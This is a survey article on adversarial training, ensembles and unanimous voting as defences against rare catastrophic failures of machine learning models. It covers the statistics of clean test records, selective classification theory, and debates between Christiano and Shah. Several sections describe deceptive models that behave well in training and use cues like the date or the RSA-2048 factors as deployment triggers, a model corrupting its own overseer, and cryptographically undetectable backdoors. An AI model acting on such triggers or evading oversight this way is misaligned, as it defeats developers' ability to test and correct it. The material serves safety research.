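# Adversarial training, ensembles and unanimous voting as defences against rare catastrophic failures of machine learning models

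## Rare catastrophic failures and the three defences

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer writes. Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on examples held back from training, but a model can score well on these and still fail disastrously on an input that wasn't in its training data. Researchers have proposed several defences. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails, train the model on them, and repeat. An ensemble is a set of models given the same task so that developers can compare or combine their outputs. Under a unanimity rule, the system acts only if every member of an ensemble agrees. Evidence on how well these defences work comes from mathematical proofs, controlled experiments, comparisons of separately built systems, and records of testing and deployment.

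### Catastrophes and average scores

In May 2016 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at UC Berkeley, defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. To meet the definition, the system must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and what it observed must be plausible, meaning that its developers have a right to expect it to cope. A child running out from behind a parked van would be a plausible observation. The definition would exclude a crash caused by a stream of camera images that no real street could produce.

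A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, used the wider term "accidents" for unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Many accidents are tolerable in small numbers, and the term "catastrophes" refers to those that are not.

An average score gives almost no protection against rare catastrophic failures. If each trip by a self-driving car earns a score between 0 and 1, a catastrophe on one trip in a million lowers the average by at most one millionth, which no developer would notice. Suppose one driving model averages 0.950 and never hits anybody, while another averages 0.951 and kills someone once in every 100,000 trips. A developer who goes by the average would choose the second. Greatly raising the penalty for a death helps less than it seems to, because the penalty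 affects the average only if a death occurs in the sample, and a sample of a few thousand trips most likely won't include one. Christiano's answer was to separate the probability of a catastrophe from the reward the system earns assuming that no catastrophe happens.

How much rare failures matter depends on what the model is used for. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish a low-stakes regime, in which no single action is catastrophic and developers should aim for good average performance, from a high-stakes regime, in which developers have to avoid worst-case failures. A film recommender belongs to the low-stakes regime and a self-driving car to the high-stakes one.

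The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* expresses the risk of catastrophic failure as a probability. Let M be the model, C a detector that reports whether an output is catastrophic, and D the distribution of inputs, meaning which inputs occur and how often. The risk is the probability that C(M(x)) reports a catastrophe when x is drawn from D. In the Center's example, running C on every output in deployment and blocking whatever it flags would take too many resources, but C can be used in training. Christiano similarly assumed that there isn't time for a quality analyst to review each turn of the steering wheel.

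### What a clean test record shows

The obvious way to estimate this probability is to draw many inputs from D, run the model on them and count the catastrophes. For rare failures the count will usually be zero, and the standard way to interpret a zero is the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

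Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. In 1983 the statistician Hanley published a paper titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons in particular heed his answer, which is that the upper limit on an operation's complication rate is above zero even when no complications have been recorded. For example, if 1,500 patients take a painkiller and none reacts badly, the rate of bad reactions could still be as high as 1 in 500.

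By this rule, three thousand clean tests bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and lowering the bound to 1 in a million takes three million clean tests. Even that may not be good enough. A fleet of cars with a true rate of one catastrophe per million trips would have ten catastrophes on average over ten million trips, and its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. If the developers find a failure and retrain the model to remove it, they have a different model and must start the count again on fresh inputs.

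The figure 3/n is only an upper limit on the failure rate, so treating it as an estimate can overstate the risk. The drug-safety paper warns that the rule can suggest frequencies higher than the real ones for some unobserved side effects. A model that has passed 3,000 tests without a failure may be perfectly safe, but the tests can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 2,000.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the failure probability is constant across them, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states. So in practice the bound holds only for inputs like those in the test.

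### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a self-driving car trained mostly on motorways encounters a shift when it enters a village. Inputs can also shift between testing and use. The bound from a clean test record then no longer applies, because it covers only inputs drawn from D.

Suppose a self-driving car's model fails whenever a certain road sign is in view, and the sign appears in one test input in ten million. If the developers run three million tests, they have roughly a 74% chance of never seeing the sign, in which case they conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. They are right for the test distribution. But if the company then sells the car in a country where the sign appears on one trip in a thousand, the failure rate there is one in a thousand. The sign is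 a trigger, a feature of the input that causes behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show.

A catastrophic generalisation failure is a catastrophe that happens because a trained model behaves badly on inputs its training did not cover. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda, describes much the same worry. It treats a model as particularly concerning if it performs well on the training distribution but still behaves unacceptably on some input.

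There is some evidence that a good score on one kind of shift is a poor guide to performance on the next, so testing for robustness to shift in general may not spare developers from having to foresee each one. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns against assuming that a model which does well on one type of reliability metric will do well on the others. The same study found that some techniques improved several metrics at once, most promisingly fine-tuning a model that already had broad training instead of starting from scratch.

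### Benign and malign failures

In February 2018, Christiano distinguished two ways that models can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In a benign failure, the model makes a mistake because it can't handle the situation. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit the failure like a bug in ordinary software. In a malign failure, the model remains competent and uses that competence to do something harmful in pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

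"Benign" and "malign" describe the cause of a failure, not how much damage it does. If a car kills a pedestrian because it mistook them for a shadow, the failure is still benign. Christiano singled out malign failures because he thought they would systematically push the world towards whatever the failing systems pursue, whereas plain mistakes would not push it in any particular direction. He also thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, which is a large concession for anyone mainly concerned with accidents like the car's.

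Researchers later studied something close to malign failure under the name goal misgeneralisation. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it as a program competently pursuing an undesired goal that leads to good performance in training situations but bad performance in novel ones. They stress that this can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly. Any goal that coincides with the intended one throughout training and diverges from it afterwards is enough, even if the goal isn't sinister.

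Christiano had a reason to hope that malign failures are easier to deal with than plain mistakes. Training is the only thing that makes the model competent, so any part of it that acts intelligently must have been doing something during training. A malign failure would therefore have to use machinery that also runs on the training data, though under different conditions, and an inspector could look for that machinery there. He called this argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. The distinction between malign failures and plain mistakes is also not always clear. If a system predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction, the search can exploit a small, innocent error in the prediction, and the system will competently pursue the wrong thing.

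### The three defences

Adversarial training needs a model, a source of candidate inputs, and a judge that can recognise a catastrophe. The source may be a team of people (a red team), a search program or another model. Whenever it produces an input on which the model fails, the developers train the model on that input and resume the search. Christiano set out this loop as a formal procedure in 2016. In principle it catches both benign and malign failures, and it can find triggers that random sampling would almost never hit. Its weakness is that the rule of three gives no bound when the search finds nothing, because the red team chooses its inputs instead of sampling them from D. The value of such a result depends on the quality of the search, which is hard to measure.

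An ensemble runs several models on the same input. The models may differ in their training data, their design, or only the random seed used in training. A program then averages their outputs, takes a majority vote, or measures how much the outputs differ, without changing the models themselves. The models should mostly agree on familiar inputs, because training pushed them all towards the same answers. They may disagree on an unfamiliar input, because nothing in training settled the answer. Disagreement can therefore be used to detect distribution shift. It works best for benign failures, where each model is in effect guessing, but it misses cases where all the models make the same guess.

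A unanimity rule lets the system act only if all of the ensemble's outputs or verdicts agree. Otherwise the system abstains, meaning that it declines to answer or act and usually passes the case to a person or to a safe default. One sound member can therefore stop a harmful action even if every other member has failed malignly. However, the rule lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the system answers. It also requires a safe default, which is easy to arrange for a chatbot but much harder for a car at speed. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) is a recent member of this family. It abstains when the models do not agree enough, and the paper states that it offers no protection when all of them are unsafe.

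### Voting under independence

The case for unanimity rests on a calculation. Suppose three models review each proposed output, and the system acts only if all three approve. Each model misses 1% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones. If their errors are independent, all three approve a given bad output with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. All three approve a given good output with probability 0.98³ ≈ 0.941, so the rule blocks about 5.9% of good outputs. Under the same assumptions, other voting rules give the following results.

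| Rule | Bad outputs that pass | Good outputs that the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 in 100 | 2% |
| Majority of three | about 3 in 10,000 | 0.12% |
| Unanimity of three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.9% |
| Unanimity of five | 1 in 10,000,000,000 | 9.6% |

The majority vote lets through fewer bad outputs than a single reviewer and also blocks fewer good ones. Requiring all three reviewers to approve an output lets through about 1/300 as many bad outputs as the majority vote, but blocks about 50 times as many good ones. That trade-off looks well worth making where a single failure is intolerable and a person is available to handle the blocked cases.

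The one-in-a-million figure depends heavily on the reviewers' errors being independent, which has yet to be tested. Independence means that one model missing a bad output makes it no likelier that the next will miss it too. Without this assumption, the single reviewers' miss rates imply only that the joint rate is between zero and 1%, and at 1% the two extra reviewers contribute nothing. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives direct reason to doubt the assumption. It found that ensembles of reward models, which score the outputs of other models during training, let some faults through because all the members had similar error patterns. A developer also cannot easily confirm the one-in-a-million figure by experiment, since by the rule of three that would take three million bad outputs without one joint miss.

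### Early history

Christiano introduced voting to this line of work in October 2016, soon after the definition of a catastrophe appeared. He suggested drawing three agents from the same source, letting them talk, having each propose an action, and choosing among the proposals by approval vote. If each agent has a small probability ε of being untrustworthy, the probability that two or more of the three are untrustworthy is about 3ε², which gives the majority figure in the table when ε = 1%.

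He saw that voting is harder to apply to intelligent agents than to ordinary redundant computers, because three copies of a calculator should all return the same number, while a question for an agent can have many good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents each pick at random and cannot recognise one another's good answers as good. Then no vote can push the error rate below 1%. He also noted that the agents need to be roughly equal in ability, since one far cleverer than the rest could steer the discussion even while outnumbered.

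By February 2018 his list of promising techniques for worst-case performance consisted of adversarial training, verification (proving that no input produces bad behaviour) and transparency (examining a model's internal workings). Earlier versions had also included implicit ensembles such as Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of plausible values for each internal parameter, so that one network acts as many. He wrote that the area might still hold useful techniques, but that he had become pessimistic enough to drop it. The remark concerns implicit ensembles, not votes among separately trained models. He gave no argument for the change, so it should probably count only as one well-placed researcher's judgement.

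## What theory says adversarial training can and cannot guarantee

If a search for failures were perfect, training on whatever it found would eventually produce a model with no failures. Most of the theory of adversarial training is about how much of that guarantee still holds when the search is imperfect, as any practical search will be.

### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement comes from research on image classifiers. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to make the average of a loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss measures how wrong the model is on input x when the correct label is y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, add an attacker who may alter each input first by adding any perturbation δ from an allowed set S. The objective becomes

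min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over examples drawn from the input distribution D. In their work S contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small fixed amount.

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop holds the model fixed and searches for the worst δ. It starts at a random point in S, then repeatedly changes each pixel slightly to raise the loss, moving back to the nearest point in S if the result is outside it. It stops when the loss no longer rises. The outer loop then adjusts θ in the usual way to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The inner loop has to run again after each adjustment because the worst δ depends on θ.

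By definition, if the loss is small for every perturbation in S, then no attack in S can fool the model. But S contains only the perturbations the developers thought to allow. If those are small pixel changes, for example, they can't turn an image of an empty road into one with a child running across it. The objective is also still an average over D, so it can be low even if the model fails on rare inputs.

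The inner loop may also miss the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks and the search climbs only the one nearest its starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height. They conjectured that no attack relying on the same gradient information would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. Their evidence is therefore reassuring enough when the goal is good accuracy under attack, but not when the goal is to avoid catastrophes.

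Some proofs show that adversarial training reaches the best robust model, but they rely on assumptions that deep networks do not meet. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) proves that its algorithm converges if the loss is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the adversary's perturbation. Roughly, the loss must have a single valley as the parameters vary and a single peak as the perturbation varies. For deep networks, the paper reports experiments instead of a proof.

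### Learning with catastrophes

Christiano's 2016 procedure lets the adversary control everything the agent observes, rather than only perturb it slightly. The agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of its observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, perhaps a human analyst, can label any transcript as catastrophic or not, including invented ones. The agent can't consult the oracle while it acts. The aim is to do as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

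With unlimited access to the oracle, the solution is simple. Before each real episode, the developers do the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If the oracle labels a transcript catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If no transcript is catastrophic, start the real episode.

This procedure provably converges, because every catastrophe the search finds is a case where the agent did badly, and a competent learning algorithm can do badly only a limited number of times before it learns. The number of passes through step 2 is therefore at most the time the algorithm needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

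The proof assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that no such policy exists if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environment will produce the disastrous outcome however the agent behaves. The developers must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's decisions. Christiano takes the second approach, since his definition requires a catastrophically bad decision. The oracle must also be able to recognise such a decision. He thought a human could do this for weak systems, but that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless, so the judge would have to be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the agent.

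The procedure is impractical because step 1 takes too much computation. An agent that receives just 100 yes-or-no observations can face 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of them, about 10³⁰. A computer testing a billion sequences per second would need about 40 trillion years for a single pass through them.

Christiano therefore replaced the exhaustive search with a game between the agent A and an adversary B, which plays the part of the environment. A and B produce a transcript by taking turns. If the transcript is catastrophic, B wins, and the transcript goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1. Otherwise, B receives a reward of −1. They repeat the game until B has failed N times in a row, and then the real episode begins.

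The game is practical to run, but there is no longer a proof that it works. It works only if B is good enough that, when B can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano wrote that the approach had serious problems and that he didn't think it could work on its own, though he expected it to combine well with other techniques.

### Oversampling failures

An adversary that can't find every failure can still restore some of the statistical guarantee if it makes failures more frequent by a known factor. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million drawn from D. By the rule of three, developers need about 3 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If a red team draws inputs in a way that raises the failure rate to one in a thousand, about 3,000 samples are enough. If those 3,000 samples produce no failures, and developers know that the red team multiplies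 the failure rate by at least 1,000, they can be 95% confident that the rate under D is at most one in a million.

*Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's, makes this precise. A learner can try out several policies where failures do no harm, and then it must commit to one. Each policy's score is its reward minus a penalty, which is its risk of catastrophe divided by a risk tolerance τ that could be as small as 10⁻²⁰. If the learner samples only from D, the number of trials it needs grows with 1/τ, which is impractical when τ is that small.

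Suppose instead that the learner has a guess about where failures lie. Let q be the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe occurs, and let q̂ be the guess. The guess has a "grain of truth" if q̂(x) ≥ q(x)/a for every input x and some known constant a. If each input either always causes a catastrophe or never does, then q puts all its weight on the failing inputs, and q̂ puts at least 1/a of its weight there. On average, at least one in every a samples from q̂ will therefore cause a catastrophe, however rare failures are under D. The number of trials now depends on a rather than τ, and setting a = 1,000 gives the 3,000 samples in the example.

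It is hard to know a, because the bound has to hold for every way of failing and every policy under consideration, not just on average. A red team might oversample bad weather a thousandfold but never draw the rare road sign that makes the car crash. Its guess then has no grain of truth for that sign, and 3,000 clean samples provide no evidence about it. The post describes the requirements as "very tricky to meet". The learner must also know D, at least one policy must be free of catastrophic risk, and failures during the trials must be harmless, so the argument would not apply to a system that could escape from its simulation.

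A second version of Taylor's idea drops the fixed D and lets an adversary choose a changing stream of situations. At each step, the learner decides whether to act or to use the step for a safety check. Over T steps, both the number of checks and the payoff it loses grow in proportion to T to the power 5/6, again regardless of τ. The share of steps used for checks therefore falls slowly, shrinking tenfold when T grows a millionfold. This version replaces the guess about where failures lie with estimates of how often to check for them. The estimates must never be too low, and their total must be at most a constant factor too high. That requirement doesn't look any easier to satisfy.

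### Failures that are ever costlier to find

Christiano's main worry was that some failures will probably escape developers however hard they test. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the first 20 failures take about 24 days in total and the first 30 take about 68 years. A computer a thousand times faster would find only ten more failures in the same time. Because the real world is much more complex than any training procedure, the deployed model would keep failing in ways that the search had no chance of finding.

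The doubling is an assumption. If the effort needed to find each new failure levelled off after the first few dozen, adversarial training would be much more promising. But a developer who has found 20 failures and then nothing for a month can't easily tell whether none remain or the search has just become too slow to find them. Christiano also mentioned that adversarial training might converge slowly or never, but he thought this problem was much less likely to be fatal to the approach.

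### Triggers that nobody can construct

A faster search would not help to find some failures. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses an example from Christiano in which a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody knew the factors when the paper was published, but the model can recognise them with a single multiplication. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce an input on which the model fails. Somebody may publish the factors one day, and the model could then encounter them in use.

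The example is contrived, but any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would work. If mathematicians have not shown that anything can satisfy the condition, the adversary may not even know whether a trigger exists. Hubinger suggested that a model whose training data includes a lot of web text might use the date, which is simple and correlates well with whether the model is still in training. He was concerned about deceptive models, which behave well in training only so that training won't change their real goals. Such a model would have a reason to look for signs of deployment that a red team can't fake.

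The search also fails if the model has no trigger and instead fails at random, with a small probability on every input. No input is then worse than another, so the adversary has nothing to find and only the statistics of repeated trials can help. If the model has behaved acceptably on m training steps, and we start from a uniform prior over its failure rate, the probability of at least one failure in n further steps is n/(m + n + 1), provided that training and deployment steps come from the same distribution. After 3 million clean steps, the chance of a failure in the next 10 million is about 77%. Hubinger considered the uniform prior conservative, but under it a model is fairly safe only if its deployment is much shorter than its training.

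### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that a stronger version of the same obstacle exists for models from a dishonest supplier. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing the application very slightly.

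One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging a signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The company builds a signature checker into the classifier. The checker treats the least significant digits of the application as the signature and the rest as the message. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the normal verdict. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier is as accurate as one without the checker.

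The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography rests on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient search can find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even if the searcher can read every weight in the network. The construction doesn't hide its signature checker, so an inspector might notice it, but adversarial training would never find the failing input it needs to train on.

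Another construction also hides the backdoor from inspectors. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can tell the result from an honest network, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For one kind of network, these are problems about integer lattices, which much post-quantum cryptography also assumes are hard. For another kind, the proof relies on a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

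These results limit what anyone can certify by examining a finished model. Suppose a training algorithm always produced perfectly robust classifiers. If an undetectable backdoor existed for that algorithm, a dishonest trainer could deliver a classifier in which a tiny change to any input could flip the output, and no efficient test would distinguish it from a robust one. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, leaves unchanged. Even a buyer who obtained an input that triggers the backdoor could not remove it by training on that input.

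They also analyse a defence that works without detecting the backdoor. It runs the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This neutralises the backdoor if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

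The theorems show that adversarial training is powerless against some possible models, but they don't show that ordinary training by an honest developer would produce one. Every construction requires someone to design the weights or rig the random numbers. Backdoors that inspection can't reveal have been proved possible only for shallow networks, and as of 2022 it was not known whether they would survive further training.

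More recent work suggests that how a backdoor gets into a model matters a great deal. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can reach the model only by poisoning, which means slipping mislabelled examples into its training data, then the rule deciding which inputs are triggers cannot be hard for a defender to reconstruct. The attacker's training run learned that rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can repeat the run and see which inputs set off the resulting model.

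This is of limited help to adversarial training, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggers to begin with. Kaneko also states that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from finding a single trigger. In the RSA-2048 case, the adversary knows the rule but still can't produce an input that satisfies it.

### Relaxed adversarial training

An adversary that can't produce a failing input might still be able to describe one. Christiano proposed letting it submit a description, which he called a pseudo-input, and Hubinger developed the idea into relaxed adversarial training. For the RSA-2048 model, the adversary would submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer would judge whether the model would behave unacceptably on such an input, and training would penalise the model if so.

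"Unacceptable" here is narrower than "bad". An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Christiano wanted a standard that a model could always meet without making a hard task much harder.

He set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model doesn't, if any exist. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass that test. Hubinger thought such a restriction might be awkward to impose and replaced it with a probability. For a description α, the overseer estimates

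P(an input in deployment fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α)

and the penalty is the largest such product the adversary can find. If the factors of RSA-2048 have a 1% chance of turning up in deployment and the model would then misbehave with 90% probability, the penalty is 0.009. An absurd description does little harm, because its first factor is close to zero.

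The overseer can't measure the second factor by running the model, because nobody has an input to run it on. It has to work out what the model would do from the model's internal computations. Descriptions therefore don't remove the difficulty of the search. The adversary could even submit "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which is accurate but leaves all the work to the overseer.

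Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, for example a person who can consult the model and use tools to inspect it. A deceptive model could therefore corrupt its own oversight. Developers could partly address this by having an earlier version they trust do the overseeing, and by retraining from just before any point where unacceptable behaviour appears.

The overseer should also assume by default that it doesn't know whether a model is acceptable. Bad models are then easier to catch, since the adversary only has to point to a plausible failure that the inspection hasn't ruled out. But good models are harder to approve, because they have to be open enough to inspection for the overseer to become confident in them. Hubinger thought the most critical condition was that a competitive, acceptable model exists, that it can be verified as acceptable, and that training can find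 it without too much trouble. He wrote that the approach has little chance of working if no suitable method of transparency exists. As of 2019 he could describe what such tools would need to reveal, such as the model's objective and its behaviour on inputs nobody can construct, but not how to build them.

### Shah's objections and Christiano's replies

Rohin Shah, later first author of the paper on goal misgeneralisation, questioned whether any of the methods on Christiano's 2018 list (adversarial training, verification and transparency) could guarantee safety. He supported research on all three because each would remove some failures, but he saw no reason to expect a strong argument that a model's worst case was safe.

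Shah noted that in adversarial training the adversary has to find every way the model could fail, because one missed failure is enough for a catastrophe. He thought an adversary with enough extra information could plausibly do this, but that doing it *knowably*, with a good argument that no failures remained, seemed very hard. Christiano's replies dealt with the other two methods, and this objection still looks right. The same gap separates the game between A and B from the exhaustive search.

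Verification needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what counts as bad behaviour. Shah considered this close to a deal-breaker because nobody can write a specification that covers everything people care about. Christiano had suggested using a slow but trusted model of the human overseer as the specification, so that verification would carry its reliability over to a faster model. Shah answered that most verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification.

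Shah accepted this but still expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, with the ratio growing as the environment became more complex. Christiano wasn't convinced that this holds in general. He thought verification might add little computation if the task takes up nearly all the model's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model close to any given one has it. Neither had a proof, and the answer probably depends on the property. "Never act without permission" looks easy to satisfy in this sense for a system that can safely do nothing, but much harder for a car on a motorway.

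Shah also doubted that transparency tools could reveal every failure in a form people would understand. Christiano hoped to find malign failures by studying the model on its training data, but Shah thought this assumed that models generalise poorly beyond that data. Christiano replied that he was assuming only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something during training, and Shah agreed that this made sense.

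That cleared up the misunderstanding, but the doubt about the tools remained, and Christiano had already raised a related problem. If developers find failures by inspection and train them away over many generations, they may remove only the failures they can understand and leave the rest. He advised teams with any doubts about their methods to treat a single potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and carrying on.

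## Unanimity with abstention in learning theory

The one-in-a-million figure for three reviewers depended on their errors being independent. Learning theorists have studied a form of unanimity that replaces independence with realisability, the assumption that a correct model is among those under consideration. Under that assumption, the system provably makes no mistakes when it answers, though it may abstain so often that it is useless.

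### The version space

In this work a hypothesis is a rule that gives every possible input a label, and a hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the learner considers. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that label every training example correctly. Under the unanimity rule, the learner answers only if every hypothesis in the version space gives a new input the same label.

If the class contains a correct hypothesis and the training labels are correct, no training example can rule that hypothesis out, so it always stays in the version space. Any label that all the hypotheses in the version space agree on is therefore correct. The learner doesn't have to know which hypothesis is correct. Even if all the others make the same error, the correct one disagrees with them, so the learner abstains.

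For example, suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and an input is positive if it is at or above some unknown threshold. If the largest negative training example is 0.42 and the smallest positive one is 0.47, every threshold above 0.42 and up to 0.47 fits the data. These thresholds all classify 0.30 as negative and 0.80 as positive, but they disagree about 0.45. The learner therefore abstains between 0.42 and 0.47, which is 5% of uniformly drawn inputs. With m uniformly drawn training examples, the gap averages about 2/m, so an average gap of 5% takes about 40 examples and one of 0.1% takes about 2,000.

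If the inputs shift after training, the learner still makes no mistakes, because the argument doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. Only its coverage can fall. For example, if every input in use fell between 0.42 and 0.47, the learner would abstain every time. A clean test record doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid mistakes after such a shift.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies selective classification, in which a learner may abstain, and proves that no learner that is certain never to err can have higher coverage than the unanimity rule. If a learner answers an input on which two consistent hypotheses disagree, the data cannot rule out that the hypothesis it contradicts is true. The common practice of abstaining when a confidence score is low is therefore not the best rule for a learner that must never err. *Reliable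 learning in challenging environments* (2023) finds that the region of agreement is also the best region to answer in when an attacker can alter the test inputs.

The learner doesn't need to list the version space, which may be infinite. It can add the new input to the training data as a positive example and check whether any hypothesis still fits all the data, then do the same with a negative label. If some hypothesis fits in each case, it abstains. For linear classifiers, which separate the two labels with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, fast algorithms can do both checks.

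### Which classes keep their coverage

For a class of N hypotheses and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the coverage is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

With 1,000 hypotheses, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner answers at least 99.3% of inputs drawn from the training distribution. But the bound contains N itself, whereas the usual bound on the error of a learner that always answers contains only ln N. In the same example, that learner's error rate is at most about 0.01%, roughly a seventieth of the 0.7% abstention rate that the unanimity bound allows. A class described by 100 yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ members, so the unanimity bound gives no guarantee until there are about 10³⁰ examples.

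For some hypothesis classes, the learner may have to abstain on nearly every input. Suppose each hypothesis labels a different input as the only positive one. Each negative example then eliminates just one hypothesis, and the learner can't classify any input it hasn't seen until it finds the positive one or eliminates nearly all the hypotheses. The search for a rare trigger looks worryingly similar.

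How well the unanimity rule works depends less on the number of hypotheses than on how much the label of one input reveals about the labels of others. The rule handles thresholds between 0 and 1 well, for example, even though there are infinitely many of them. But if a class is flexible enough to fit any labels, the hypotheses that fit the training data never all agree about an unseen input.

For linear classifiers, coverage can be high or zero, depending on the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one positive and one negative. Any line between the arcs is correct, and an ordinary learner soon becomes very accurate. But between any two neighbouring training points on an arc, some line can cut off the piece of arc between them without misclassifying any training example. The classifiers in the version space therefore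 disagree about every point on the arcs except the training points themselves, and coverage is zero however large the training set is. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the rule in this case "a trivial algorithm".

Coverage recovers if the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell curves) and a linear classifier labels them correctly. The share of abstentions then shrinks roughly as (ln m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of features. El-Yaniv and Wiener took this as a strong sign that the rule could be useful in practice. For two features and a million examples, the expression is about 0.036, leaving out constants, which supports their optimism. For ten features, the numerator alone is about 10¹¹⁴, so the bound is uninformative for images, which have thousands of features.

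### Learners that know what they know

The coverage bounds assume that inputs come from the training distribution. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops that assumption and lets an adversary choose every input. The learner must either answer to within ε of the truth or output "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct answer. A single wrong answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The learner is judged by the number of times it may have to output "I don't know".

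For a finite class of N hypotheses without noise, the unanimity rule abstains at most N − 1 times, because the label revealed after each abstention rules out at least one remaining hypothesis. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict whether a given group of patrons will fight, when one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the owner has to abstain at most 379 times. An owner who memorised the result for every group could have to abstain about a million times.

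A learner of linear functions of d variables needs to abstain at most d times, because it can work out the value at a new input whenever that input is a linear combination of earlier ones. Other simple classes can require far more abstentions. One example is the class of rules of the form "dangerous if features 3, 8 and 21 are all present", with 40 features to choose from. A learner that guesses "not dangerous" when unsure will make at most 41 mistakes on such a rule, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of a million times.

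Here, even the threshold example has no limit on the number of abstentions. An adversary can keep choosing inputs just inside one end of the gap, so that each answer narrows the gap only slightly.

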